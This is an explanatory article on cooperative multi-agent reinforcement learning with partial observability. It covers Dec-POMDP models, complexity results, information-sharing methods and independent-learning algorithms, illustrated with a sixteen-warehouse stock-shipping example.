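# Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning with partial states and actions: how local agents coordinate, where they fail and what is at risk

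## The problem: a team in which no agent sees everything

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how several decision-makers, or agents, can learn by trial and error to act together towards one goal. The agents may be robots, traffic lights or the controllers of generators on a power grid. After each action they receive a number, the reward, and they adjust their behaviour to collect more reward over time, without being told which actions are right.

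In a large system each agent usually sees only part of what is going on, which researchers call partial observability. A traffic light can count the cars at its own junction but not those two streets away, and it has no information about what the next light will do.

### Sixteen warehouses

Zhang and Zavlanos (2020), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observations*, tested their method on a problem that also serves well as an illustration. Sixteen agents sit on a four-by-four grid; think of each as a warehouse. At every step t, warehouse i holds a stock mᵢ, faces a local demand dᵢ that rises and falls in a noisy cycle, and sends a fraction aᵢⱼ of its stock to each neighbour j. Its next stock is what it kept, plus what came in, minus the demand:

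mᵢ(t+1) = mᵢ(t) − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(t) mᵢ(t) + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ(t) mⱼ(t) − dᵢ(t)

A warehouse with stock in hand receives a reward of 0. One that has run short, so that mᵢ is negative, receives −mᵢ², so the penalty for a shortage of two units is four times the penalty for a shortage of one. Each warehouse sees only its own stock and demand.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the global state is everything about the system that affects what happens next. In this example, it consists of all sixteen stocks and demands, and the point each demand has reached in its cycle. The local observation of warehouse i is the pair (mᵢ, dᵢ). Its action is the set of fractions it ships, and the sixteen actions together form the joint action. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its action from what it sees or remembers. The return is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted: r(0) + γr(1)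 + γ²r(2) + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Zhang and Zavlanos set γ to 0.75, so a shortage ten steps ahead weighs about 6 per cent as much as the same shortage now. The team's return is the average of the sixteen individual returns.

Suppose warehouse A holds 4 units, its neighbour B holds 1, and each faces a demand of 2. If A ships nothing, A ends the step with 2 and B with −1. Their rewards are 0 and −1, an average of −0.5. If A ships one unit, both rewards are 0. A's own reward is 0 either way, so A can learn from this step to ship the unit only if its learning signal reflects the team's return.

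The usual way to supply such a signal is the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of a policy's parameters raises the return fastest. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, proved a version for teams. Write J for the team's return, θᵢ for the parameters of agent i's policy πᵢ, s for the global state and a for the joint action. Then

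∇ᵢJ = E[ ∇ᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) · Q(s, a) ]

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to θᵢ, E is the average over the states and actions that the current policies produce, and Q(s, a) is the team's expected return after joint action a in state s. In words: try actions, and make each one more likely in proportion to how well the team did after it. Since nobody knows Q in advance, the agents learn an estimate of it, called a critic. Methods that train a policy and a critic side by side go by the name actor-critic.

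Agent i can compute the first factor from its own policy, but the second, Q(s, a), depends on the global state and every agent's action. For example, whether A should ship a unit depends on whether B is short and whether another neighbour is already supplying B, and A can see neither. Much of the work on partial observability consists of ways to replace Q(s, a) with something an agent can obtain.

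### Two models of the team

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the current state and joint action fix the probabilities of what comes next, so that earlier history adds nothing. Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

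- I is the set of agents;
- S is the set of global states, with a probability distribution over starting states;
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i, and a joint action a contains one action from each agent;
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′;
- R(s, a) is the single reward that the whole team receives;
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive;
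- O(a, s′, o) is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation o after action a has led to state s′;
- H is the number of steps and γ the discount factor; most problems use only one of the two.

At each step, all agents act at once, the state changes, each agent receives its own observation, and the team receives its reward. Agents in the basic model, a Dec-POMDP, cannot explicitly share information, as *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) notes. Each agent must therefore choose its actions using a local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), where the local history hᵢ is the record of its own past actions and observations. The joint policy is the product of the local policies.

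An agent's history matters because one observation can fit several states. A warehouse agent that reads a demand of 2 cannot tell whether demand is rising or falling, but two readings in a row would show the trend unless noise hid it. Amato warns that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. If every agent saw the full state, planning would reduce to an ordinary single-agent problem of finding the best joint action for each state, and each agent would then carry out its part. When agents cannot see the full state, finding the best joint policy is far harder computationally.

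A Dec-POMDP leaves open who affects whom. The networked Markov decision process adds that structure. In the version of Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, each agent i has its own local state sᵢ, and the global state is the list (s₁, …, sₙ). A graph links the agents, and Nᵢ denotes agent i together with its direct neighbours. The transition probabilities then split into local factors:

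P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ Pᵢ(sᵢ′ | s(Nᵢ), aᵢ)

where s(Nᵢ) stands for the states of the agents in Nᵢ. What happens to an agent next depends on its own action and on the current states around it, and on nothing further off. The reward splits too, into local rewards rᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) whose average the team tries to maximise, and each policy πᵢ(aᵢ | sᵢ) uses the agent's own state alone. The warehouses need a slight extension, which Qu and colleagues allow for, since a warehouse's next stock also depends on what its neighbours ship. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, keep the same structure but maximise the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum.

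"Partial" also tends to mean different things in the two models. In a Dec-POMDP, an observation can be a noisy or ambiguous signal about the state. In much of the networked literature, it is an exact reading of a few entries of the state, and the agents' readings together would recover the full state. Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the second meaning and explicitly exclude noisy sensors. Exact partial readings are the milder condition, and a guarantee proved for them does not automatically carry over to noisy sensors.

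### One shared reward, or a sum of private ones

In the Dec-POMDP the whole team receives a single reward R, whereas in the warehouse problem each agent receives its own reward rᵢ and the goal is to maximise their average. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Su and Lu, 2024) treats the shared reward as a special case of the sum in which all the private rewards are equal. The same policies are best whether the team maximises the sum or the average.

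What each agent can measure makes a large difference. An agent with a shared reward learns after every step how the team did, even if it cannot tell why, whereas an agent with a private reward does not learn how the team did. Zhang and Zavlanos point out that a method that gives every agent the global reward is hard to apply when that reward is a sum over separate sites, because the rewards from all the sites first have to be added up.

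### Four things an agent may lack

"Partial information" can refer to any of four gaps, and a method that copes with one may be helpless before another.

An agent may not see the global state. Warehouse A, with 4 units in stock, then cannot tell whether warehouse B is short or full that day, so it must act the same way in both cases.

An agent may not see the other agents' actions. For example, an agent managing a warehouse can calculate how much stock arrived in total from its old stock, new stock, demand and shipments, but not how much each of the others sent. It therefore can't tell whose decision caused a good or bad outcome.

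Seeing the full state does not, in general, let an agent compute the other agents' rewards. The warehouse problem is an exception, because each reward there follows from a stock level and an agent that saw all the stocks could compute all the rewards. Zhang, Yang and colleagues let every agent see the full state but assume that each agent knows only its own reward function, which may correspond to a different task from its neighbour's.

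Finally, an agent may not know the others' policies. Seeing what a neighbour did today does not reveal what it would do in another state, or what it will do after its next round of learning. Jiang and colleagues write down the transition probability that a lone learner faces:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

Here a₋ᵢ denotes the actions of all agents except i, π₋ᵢ denotes their policies, and the sum is over all possible a₋ᵢ. From agent i's perspective, the other agents' policies are part of the environment, so the environment changes whenever they learn.

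### What each family of methods assumes

Methods differ in which of these gaps they fill and when. Many fill them only during training, and each agent acts on its own once the policies are in use.

Independent learning does not supply the information each agent lacks. Each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the rest of the team as part of the environment. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) trains trading agents this way. The exact gradient would assign credit to the joint action given every agent's history, but no agent observes the joint action or all the histories, so the agents follow an approximation. In *MATES* (2026), too, neither the policies nor the critics receive the global state or the joint action.

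Consensus methods let agents average numbers with their neighbours until each holds roughly the network-wide mean, which makes up for the missing rewards. In neighbourhood methods, each agent uses data only from its k-hop neighbourhood, meaning all agents within k links. Centralised training with decentralised execution gives the learning algorithm information about the whole system, but the policies it produces use only local observations. Amato describes this as the most common arrangement. In *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025), for instance, the algorithm has all the agents' histories and the global state, while each policy uses only its own agent's history. This approach requires a separate training phase, typically in a simulator, which is not available to a team that has to learn while operating.

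| Family | What an agent or its critic sees in training | What a policy sees in use |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | Own observations and actions, and the reward the agent receives | Own observations |
| Consensus with full view (Zhang and colleagues, 2018) | Global state, joint action, own reward, neighbours' critic parameters | Global state |
| Consensus with partial view (Zhang and Zavlanos) | Own observations and reward, neighbours' estimates of the team's return | Own observations |
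| Neighbourhood methods (Qu and colleagues) | States, actions and value estimates of agents within k links, own reward | Own state |
| Centralised training, decentralised execution | Global state, all observations and actions, team reward | Own observations, usually with memory |

The paper in the second row of the table calls its method "fully decentralized" because each agent receives its reward and executes its action locally. However, its model assumes that all agents observe the global state and the joint action. Later papers have kept this usage. *Finite-Time Analysis of Fully Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (2022) assumes a state space that all agents observe, and *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the 2018 algorithm, including the step in which every agent observes the joint action. *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially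 Observable Environments* (2025) starts from the same problem in another actor-critic method, MAOPAC, which needs every agent to know the global state.

Jiang and colleagues use the same phrase much more strictly, to mean that no agent obtains any information from any other, in training or in use. Their definition excludes even consensus methods, because neighbours exchange messages. The inputs to a method's policy and critic are therefore a better guide than the label to whether it would work for the warehouses.

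### The coupling graph and the communication graph

The word "networked" is similarly ambiguous. In the model of Qu and colleagues, a link means that one agent's state directly affects what happens to another. These links form the coupling graph. In the 2018 model of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, a link means that two agents can exchange messages. These links form the communication graph and may change from step to step.

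The coupling graph and the communication graph need not match. Zhang and Zavlanos state explicitly that theirs are independent. Their warehouses pass stock along a grid but send messages along a chain. The grid has 24 links and a chain of sixteen warehouses has 15, so at least nine pairs that exchange stock directly cannot send each other messages directly. The two graphs can also differ in wireless networks, one of the examples that Qu and colleagues give. Two users who share an access point are neighbours in the coupling graph because their packets can collide, whether or not they can exchange messages.

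Agents can be coupled in more than one way. Syed and Bai use separate graphs for who affects whose state, who observes whom, and who affects whose reward. In their example of heating a building, heat leaks through shared walls, so the state graph links adjacent rooms. Each controller measures only its own room and is rewarded only for that room's temperature, so the observation and reward graphs have no links between rooms.

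In the algorithm of Qu and colleagues, each agent needs messages from every agent within k links of it in the coupling graph. If the communication graph does not reach that far, the messages must be relayed. Qu and colleagues concede that communication beyond direct neighbours may be unrealistic for some applications.

### Why not share everything?

If every agent could see all the data at every moment, most of these distinctions would disappear. The most obvious obstacle is communication, because sending every state and action across many links loads the network, and a central controller has to exchange data with every agent. Zhang, Yang and colleagues add that in sensor networks and transport systems such a controller may not exist or may be expensive to install, and that relying on one makes the system less robust to attack.

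Information takes longer to travel between agents that are farther apart. A report from one end of the warehouse chain needs fifteen relays to reach the other, while no two warehouses on the grid are more than six links apart. With one relay per step, a shortage could spread to a warehouse well before the report of it arrived. Privacy can also limit what each agent sees, because separate firms or households may be unwilling to disclose their stocks, loads or rewards. The summaries they exchange instead can also reveal some private information.

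Even if the warehouses could share information freely and instantly, there would be too many combinations of state and action. If each warehouse had only ten stock levels and four possible shipments, and we ignored demand, one warehouse would have 40 combinations. A warehouse and its four neighbours would have 40⁵, about a hundred million, and all sixteen warehouses would have 40¹⁶, about 4 × 10²⁵. A table of Q(s, a) needs an entry for each combination, and every added warehouse multiplies the total by 40. Neural networks and other approximations avoid storing the table, but Qu and colleagues note that it is often unclear how much performance they give up.

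## What makes the problem hard for any algorithm

Suppose one computer had a perfect model of the warehouses, including every transition probability and reward, and had to work out all sixteen policies before the first day. The agents would have nothing to learn, but the computer's problem would still be hard because each policy must later run on one warehouse's observations alone.

### Counting joint policies

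The possible policies are easier to count for a smaller team. Consider two agents with two actions each, where each agent receives one of two observations after every step. A deterministic policy lists an action for every sequence of observations the agent could have received so far. The list doesn't need to include the agent's own past actions, because the policy and the observations determine them. If the task lasts one step, the list has one entry, so there are two possible policies. If it lasts two steps, the list needs one entry for the first step and one for each observation that might follow, so there are 2³ = 8 policies. Three steps need 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 entries. Any policy for one agent can be paired with any policy for the other, so the number of joint policies is the square of the number of individual policies.

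| Steps | Entries in one agent's list | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 × 10⁹ | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | about 8 × 10⁶¹⁵ |

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, also gives the figure for three steps. The number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps, because it is exponential in the number of entries, which is itself exponential in the number of steps.

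The problem is hard because the choices in the two agents' policies depend on one another, not merely because there are many policies to search. A single controller that received both agents' observations would have even more policies to choose from, about 4.4 × 10¹² for three steps, but it would not have to search through them. It could start at the last step, pick the best joint action for each record of observations separately, and work backwards. Two separate agents cannot do this, because whatever agent 1 does after a given record has to serve for every record that agent 2 might hold at that moment, and vice versa.

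Garrido-Merchán illustrates the dependence with two rescuers. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each rescuer receives a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8 and must enter a door without talking to the other. They score 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the other door, and a penalty if they choose different doors. A planner who saw both signals would always send them through the same door and score 6.0 on average.

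When the penalty for splitting up is 2 points, the rescuers do best to follow their own signals, and they average 5.36 points. When the penalty is 20, following the signals averages −0.4, and the best pair of rules is for both rescuers to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, which averages 0. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, but they conflict 32 per cent of the time, so ignoring them is better once the penalty exceeds 18.75 points.

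### Two agents, one tiling

The rescuers' problem has only sixteen pairs of rules to compare, so anyone can solve it by hand. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) studied how the effort grows in general. They asked whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy whose expected total reward over a given number of steps is at least a target K. They proved that this yes-or-no question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, provided that the number of steps is smaller than the number of states.

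NEXP, short for nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in time exponential in the length of the input. "Complete" means that the Dec-POMDP belongs to this class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for Dec-POMDPs would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NEXP.

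The proof builds a team problem out of a tiling puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether an n-by-n grid, for a given n, can be filled with square tiles of given types, under rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. In the team problem of Bernstein and colleagues, the environment picks two squares of the grid at random, one binary digit at a time, and shows each agent one of them. Each agent then names a tile type. The team receives 0 if the two answers could belong to one legal tiling, and −1 otherwise. To receive 0, the agents must give the same tile for the same square, a prescribed tile for the top left corner, and tiles that fit together for adjacent squares.

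Neither agent knows which square the other has seen, so to answer correctly for every possible pair, both must use the same complete, legal tiling, agreed in advance. The team can therefore reach an expected reward of 0 exactly when a legal tiling exists. The problem description stays short because the state records only how the two squares relate, not their positions. For a grid about a million squares wide, the environment needs only 80 steps to choose the two positions, but the joint policy has to encode about 10¹² tiles.

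If one agent saw both squares, the task would be trivial. It could look up any pair of tiles that satisfies the rules for those two squares, without having to keep its answers consistent from one occasion to the next. The task is hard because each agent must commit to a plan for observations that the other agent cannot check.

### How the team compares with a single agent

With only one decision-maker, the problem falls into lower complexity classes. A fully observed Markov decision process is P-complete, so an algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the model. The partially observed version, the POMDP, is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

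| Problem, with a finite number of steps | What the decision-makers see | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, fully observed | The state | P-complete |
| Team, fully observed | Each agent sees the state | Polynomial in the numbers of states and joint actions |
| One agent, partially observed | Signals about the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Team whose pooled observations determine the state | Local observations | NEXP-complete |
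| Dec-POMDP | Local observations | NEXP-complete |

A single agent with partial observations can condense its history into a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. An agent in a team needs more than this, because its teammates act on histories it has not seen. Warehouse A would also need probabilities for what warehouse B has observed, and B's actions depend in turn on what B expects A to do. Garrido-Merchán gives this as the structural reason for the jump in complexity.

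By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time algorithm. NEXP contains all of those problems, so P and NEXP differ, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. This result does not depend on any unproven conjecture. For a single agent, nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE, so a polynomial-time algorithm for POMDPs is implausible but not ruled out. Bernstein and colleagues expect exact algorithms for Dec-POMDPs to need doubly exponential time in the worst case, but they prove only that the time must be more than exponential if NEXP is larger than its deterministic counterpart, EXP.

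The problem remains hard even when the agents' pooled observations determine the full state, because each agent has to act before anyone can pool them. The 2000 paper showed this for three or more agents by taking a hard problem for two agents and adding a third that sees the entire state but has only one action and affects nothing. The pooled observations then determine the state, but the other two agents know no more than before. The question stayed open for exactly two agents until the journal version of 2002, in which Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved the same hardness. The warehouses are close to this case, since their combined readings leave out only the point that each demand has reached in its cycle.

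The problem falls into a lower complexity class if the agents interact less. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) classifies the jointly observed problem as NP-complete when each agent's transitions and observations are independent of the others', so that only the reward links them. Warehouses that ship stock to one another don't meet this condition. The same work proves that the problem remains NEXP-complete if the only change is to give the team a goal state to reach.

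If the task has no fixed end, finding an exactly optimal joint policy is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it for every instance. But *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes a method that comes within any chosen margin of the best return using finite time and memory. This is plausible because later rewards are discounted. With the warehouses' discount factor of 0.75, rewards after the first twenty steps carry about 0.3 per cent of the total weight, so a long enough finite plan loses very little return.

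### Common information and the imaginary coordinator

The problem is different when agents share some of what they see. Common information is what every agent knows and knows that the others know. Anything else an agent knows is its private information. If all the warehouses shared their readings and shipments with a one-step delay, the common information would be the full record up to yesterday, and each warehouse's private information would be today's reading.

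An imaginary coordinator who sees only the common information c cannot choose good actions, because these depend on private information. But it can give each agent i a prescription, a function gᵢ from private information to actions, such as "if today's stock is below 3, ship nothing; otherwise ship one unit north". Each agent then applies its prescription to its own private information and takes the resulting action. Garrido-Merchán restates a 2013 theorem by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis that the coordinator's task is an ordinary single-agent POMDP as long as no agent forgets common information. The POMDP's hidden state consists of the true state s and all agents' private information p. The coordinator's belief is P(s, p | c), and its best strategy gives the best joint policy. The agents don't need an actual coordinator, since each knows c and can compute the same prescriptions for itself.

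The translation is exact, but the problem remains hard because there are so many possible prescriptions. An agent with ten possible readings and four possible shipments has 4¹⁰ of them, about a million, and sixteen such agents have about 2 × 10⁹⁶ combinations at every step. If the agents share nothing, each one's private information is its entire history, and the coordinator must effectively choose whole policies in advance.

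### What sharing buys, and on what conditions

Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, asked when this approach leads to a manageable algorithm. Their answer combines sharing with a condition on the sensors, called observability. Let b and b′ be any two probability distributions over states, and let Ob and Ob′ be the distributions of the team's pooled observations that they produce. For some constant κ > 0, the condition requires

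‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ κ ‖b − b′‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. In words, different beliefs about the state must lead to noticeably different readings. A sensor that reports the true state with probability κ and a random one otherwise satisfies it. The condition applies to the pooled observations, so a single agent's sensors may be much poorer.

Liu and Zhang prove that sharing and observability are both necessary in general. With only one of them, even computing an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard. An approximate equilibrium is a joint policy that no agent can improve much by changing only its own part, and it may still be far worse than the team's best policy.

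Their method also requires that beliefs not depend on strategy. Once c is known, the probabilities of the state and of the private information must be the same whichever policies the agents followed earlier. The algorithm can then work backwards through time without tracking every possible past policy. There are still too many cases, because the common record lengthens at every step, so Liu and Zhang keep only its most recent part. Under observability, new readings steadily reduce the effect of a wrong starting belief. If the window's length in steps is about a constant times κ⁻⁴ log(S/ε), where S is the number of states, the average error in the belief stays below ε.

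The result is an algorithm that learns an approximate equilibrium from sampled episodes, without knowing the model, in a time and with a number of samples of the order of

(AO)^(C κ⁻⁴ log(SHO/(κε))) · log(1/δ)

Here A and O are the numbers of joint actions and joint observations, H is the number of steps, ε is the permitted error, δ is the permitted probability of failure and C is a constant. The bound holds for several patterns of sharing, including full sharing and sharing with a one-step delay. An expression with a logarithm in the exponent like this is called quasi-polynomial. For a problem of size n = 1,000, the quasi-polynomial n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, whereas the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

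The bound is far better than that of a doubly exponential search, but it is not a practical running time. With a sensor quality of κ = 0.1, the exponent contains a factor of 10,000. A and O are products over all the agents, so for the sixteen warehouses AO is again 40¹⁶. Liu and Zhang list this exponential growth with the number of agents as an open problem, along with the lack of a fully decentralised algorithm.

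Finding the team's best policy is harder than finding an equilibrium, because at each step the algorithm must choose the best combination of prescriptions, which is NP-hard even for two agents. Liu and Zhang identify three structures that make this step tractable: only one agent at a time influences the state, and the reward is a sum of separate terms; the agents form a hierarchy in which each knows everything that the one below it knows; or states, observations and rewards all split into independent parts. For agents that share information with a one-step delay, Liu and Zhang's guarantee of a near-optimal team policy requires the third structure, which warehouses that exchange stock do not have.

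Liu and Zhang varied the sharing delay from zero to infinity in three simulated tasks with moving particles, using two standard learning algorithms. Shorter delays brought faster learning and higher final rewards, except for one algorithm on one task. They also tested their own method on two small benchmarks. In one, two agents must locate a tiger behind one of two doors. Over seven steps, the method scored 37.72, while two earlier methods scored −7.99 and −13.92. In the other, a box-pushing task, its margins over the better earlier method were much smaller, and at three steps the earlier method scored slightly higher, 64.22 to 62.78.

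In a follow-up, *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) let the agents decide what to share but add a penalty for sharing. They sort problems by who knows what before any optional message. In a quasi-classical structure, an agent whose situation depends on another's earlier action also knows what that other agent knew when it acted. Without this property, the problem remains PSPACE-hard even under observability, because when the penalty is high, messages may never close the gap between what the agents know. With it, quasi-polynomial planning and learning are again possible for several patterns of sharing, subject to further conditions. For instance, the agents must decide what to send using only common information, because the problem is NP-hard if they may also use private information.

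The tests start from a one-step delay and add optional messages. On the tiger benchmark over ten steps, the average score rises from 3.31 without extra messages to 3.69 when messages carry a small penalty and 3.87 with full sharing. On a small grid task, the score rises from 0.73 without extra messages to 1.03 when messages carry a small penalty, but is only 0.15 with full sharing. Extra information that carries no penalty cannot lower the best achievable return, since agents can ignore it. The drop must therefore come from the search for a policy, which has more to process when every agent knows more.

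### From worst cases to a particular system

A complexity theorem describes how the computation needed to solve a class of problems grows, measured on the hardest members. A particular power grid or chain of warehouses is only one member and may be easier. The tiling construction depends on a reward that penalizes any mismatch between answers to a vast number of possible questions, and the theorem doesn't imply that a stock network with smooth penalties for shortages contains such a problem. Problems in an easy class can still be impractical to solve. A fully observed team problem can be solved in time polynomial in the number of joint actions, but sixteen warehouses with four possible shipments each have more than four billion joint actions.

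Garrido-Merchán points out that collecting more data does not remove a planning limit, since unlimited data would at best reveal the model. Practical methods therefore aim for less than an optimal solution, usually a stationary point, where small changes to the policies no longer help. In physical control, even that search can face a separate obstacle, because the controllers that keep a system stable may form disconnected sets. The rescuer example also gives a reason to audit a benchmark before concluding that a team uses its observations, because the best policy ignores them when the penalty for splitting up is large enough.

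Inventory problems provide direct evidence of where exact methods stop being practical. *Coordinated Communication and Inventory Optimization in Multi-Retailer Supply Chains* (2025) applies the coordinator's view to several retailers who can choose when to share information. Its approximate algorithm finds near-optimal solutions when there are few retailers, modest stock limits and few levels of demand, but larger cases need further approximations. The solutions to small cases suggest rules that a larger network could try, such as sharing data when any retailer sees a large jump in demand and not sharing it while stock is plentiful.

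## What goes wrong when each agent learns on its own

Independent learning, in which each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment, is the simplest way to train a team. It needs no messages between agents, no central trainer and no stored values for joint actions.

A small game from the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues on networked agents shows most of the difficulties. Two agents each choose a or b at the same time. The team receives 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if their choices differ. The game has only one state, so nothing about the state is hidden. A controller that acted for both agents would choose a for both.

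### A moving target

Q-learning, a standard algorithm for a single agent, keeps a table of values Q(s, a), its estimates of the best return available after action a in state s. After each step it moves one entry towards a fresh estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, r the reward, s′ the next state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. If a single agent sees the state, keeps trying every action in every state, and lowers α at a suitable rate, the table converges to the optimal values. The proof also requires a stationary environment, which means that whenever the agent takes action a in state s, the reward and the next state come from the same probability distributions. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) explains that this assumption fails in a team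 because the teammates are learning too.

In the matching game, let q be the probability that agent 2 chooses a. For agent 1, a is worth 2q on average and b is worth 1 − q. While q is 0.2, b is better, by 0.8 to 0.4. If agent 2 later moves to q = 0.6, a is better, by 1.2 to 0.4. Agent 1's table mixes rewards from both periods, and agent 2 has meanwhile been adapting to agent 1. The single-agent proof doesn't rule out that the two tables keep changing in response to each other forever.

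Partial observability makes independent learning harder. Amato explains that each agent faces a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state includes the other agents' histories as well as the state of the system. The agent could try to solve this POMDP if its teammates' policies were fixed, but the POMDP keeps changing as they learn. In late 2024, Amato wrote that it was still an open question under what assumptions independent Q-learning converges, and to what, although the method can perform well in practice.

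Independent learners that use neural networks store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. This causes a further problem in a team, because the buffer fills with records of how teammates behaved before they learned better. Jiang and colleagues call these records obsolete as well as non-stationary. Some early multi-agent systems performed better without the buffer. One remedy is to add the training iteration and the current rate of exploration to the state, so that the network can distinguish old data from new. Another is for all agents to train on the same episodes and time steps, which they can do without exchanging messages if they agree on a random seed beforehand.

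### Repairs and their assumptions

One family of repairs relies on optimism. In distributed Q-learning, a method from 2000, an entry can rise but never fall:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← max{ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′) }

The reason is that a poor result may only mean that a teammate was exploring. If both agents happen to choose a in a single round of the matching game, each agent's entry for a becomes 2, and no later mismatch can lower it. When every agent sees the state and nothing in the environment is random, the method reaches the best joint policy, provided that each agent also remembers which action gave it its best value. Without that memory, if choosing b together also earned a reward of 2, both actions would have the same value for each agent, and the agents could choose differently.

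The method fails when outcomes are random. Suppose one action pays 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, while another always pays 2. Their averages are 1 and 2, but an optimistic table will hold 10 and 2. Hysteretic Q-learning also lets entries fall, but with a smaller learning rate β. The entry for the first action then settles around 10α/(α + 9β), which is 5.3 if β is a tenth of α and 1.8 if it is half. Only the second setting leads to the right choice, so the right ratio depends on how random the outcomes are, which the agent does not know. Lenient Q-learning starts out optimistic and becomes less so for each state-action pair as visits to that pair accumulate. It has to store an extra number for every state-action pair, or for every history-action pair under partial observability.

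A more recent method, BQL, separates chance from teammates' behaviour. For each way the teammates might behave, it averages over chance, and then it takes the maximum over behaviours. This would give the gamble above its correct value of 1. According to Jiang and colleagues, BQL converges to the best joint policy even in random environments if the agent can sample every transition probability that its teammates' policies might produce. Its neural-network version does not strictly meet this condition, because it keeps one buffer instead of one for each behaviour and relies on the teammates' changes to supply variety. In I2Q, a related method, each agent learns as if the others always responded with their best actions. Jiang and colleagues report a way to estimate the transitions this requires, but only for deterministic environments.

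Agents can also take turns learning. In MA2QL, one agent learns while the others keep their policies fixed, so each learner faces a stationary problem. This converges to a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. In the matching game, that equilibrium can be the pair of b's. The convergence guarantee requires each agent to collect fresh data at every turn, and the agents have to agree on whose turn it is.

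DPO and TVPO, which adjust policies directly, limit how far each agent's policy can move in one update so that the team's return cannot fall, even though all agents update at once. The return therefore converges, though possibly to less than the best value. The practical versions replace the large constants in the proofs with adaptive ones. In early 2024, Jiang and colleagues listed finding a policy-based method that provably reaches the best joint policy as an open problem.

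These repairs are designed for a shared reward. If each agent receives a private reward instead, an independent learner can only maximise its own return, and the team problem becomes a game between agents with different goals. Methods for this setting aim for a Nash equilibrium, but finding one is PPAD-complete in general, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for PPAD-complete problems. V-learning finds a weaker equilibrium, in which the agents' policies may be correlated. It needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes, where H is the number of steps, S the number of global states, A the largest number of actions available to any one agent and ε the permitted error. With four possible shipments per warehouse, A is 4, whereas the number of joint actions is 4¹⁶. But S still grows exponentially with the number of warehouses, and at the equilibrium a warehouse may still leave its neighbour short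 of stock.

### Independent learners that do find the best policy

Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that independent learners with a common interest can reach a team-optimal policy even when the environment is random. Each agent observes the global state and its own actions and costs, but not the other agents' actions. This assumption is realistic when one sensor can send the global state to every agent. In one of their examples, an overhead camera tracks an object and broadcasts its position to an array of small air jets that push it along.

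The algorithm, Independent Team Q-learning, divides time into long phases that begin and end together for all agents. During a phase, each agent runs ordinary Q-learning while following one deterministic policy, apart from occasional random actions. Because no agent changes its policy, the environment is stationary during the phase. At the end, each agent adds up the Q-values of its policy over all states. The paper works with costs, so a lower total is better. The agent then compares this total with its lowest total over a window of recent phases, plus a small tolerance.

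If the score meets that standard, the agent usually keeps its policy or switches to a best reply to the others, but with a small probability γ (not the discount factor here) it picks a policy at random. If the score falls short, it picks a random policy with a much larger probability κ. As a result, the team rarely leaves the best joint policy but quickly abandons poor ones.

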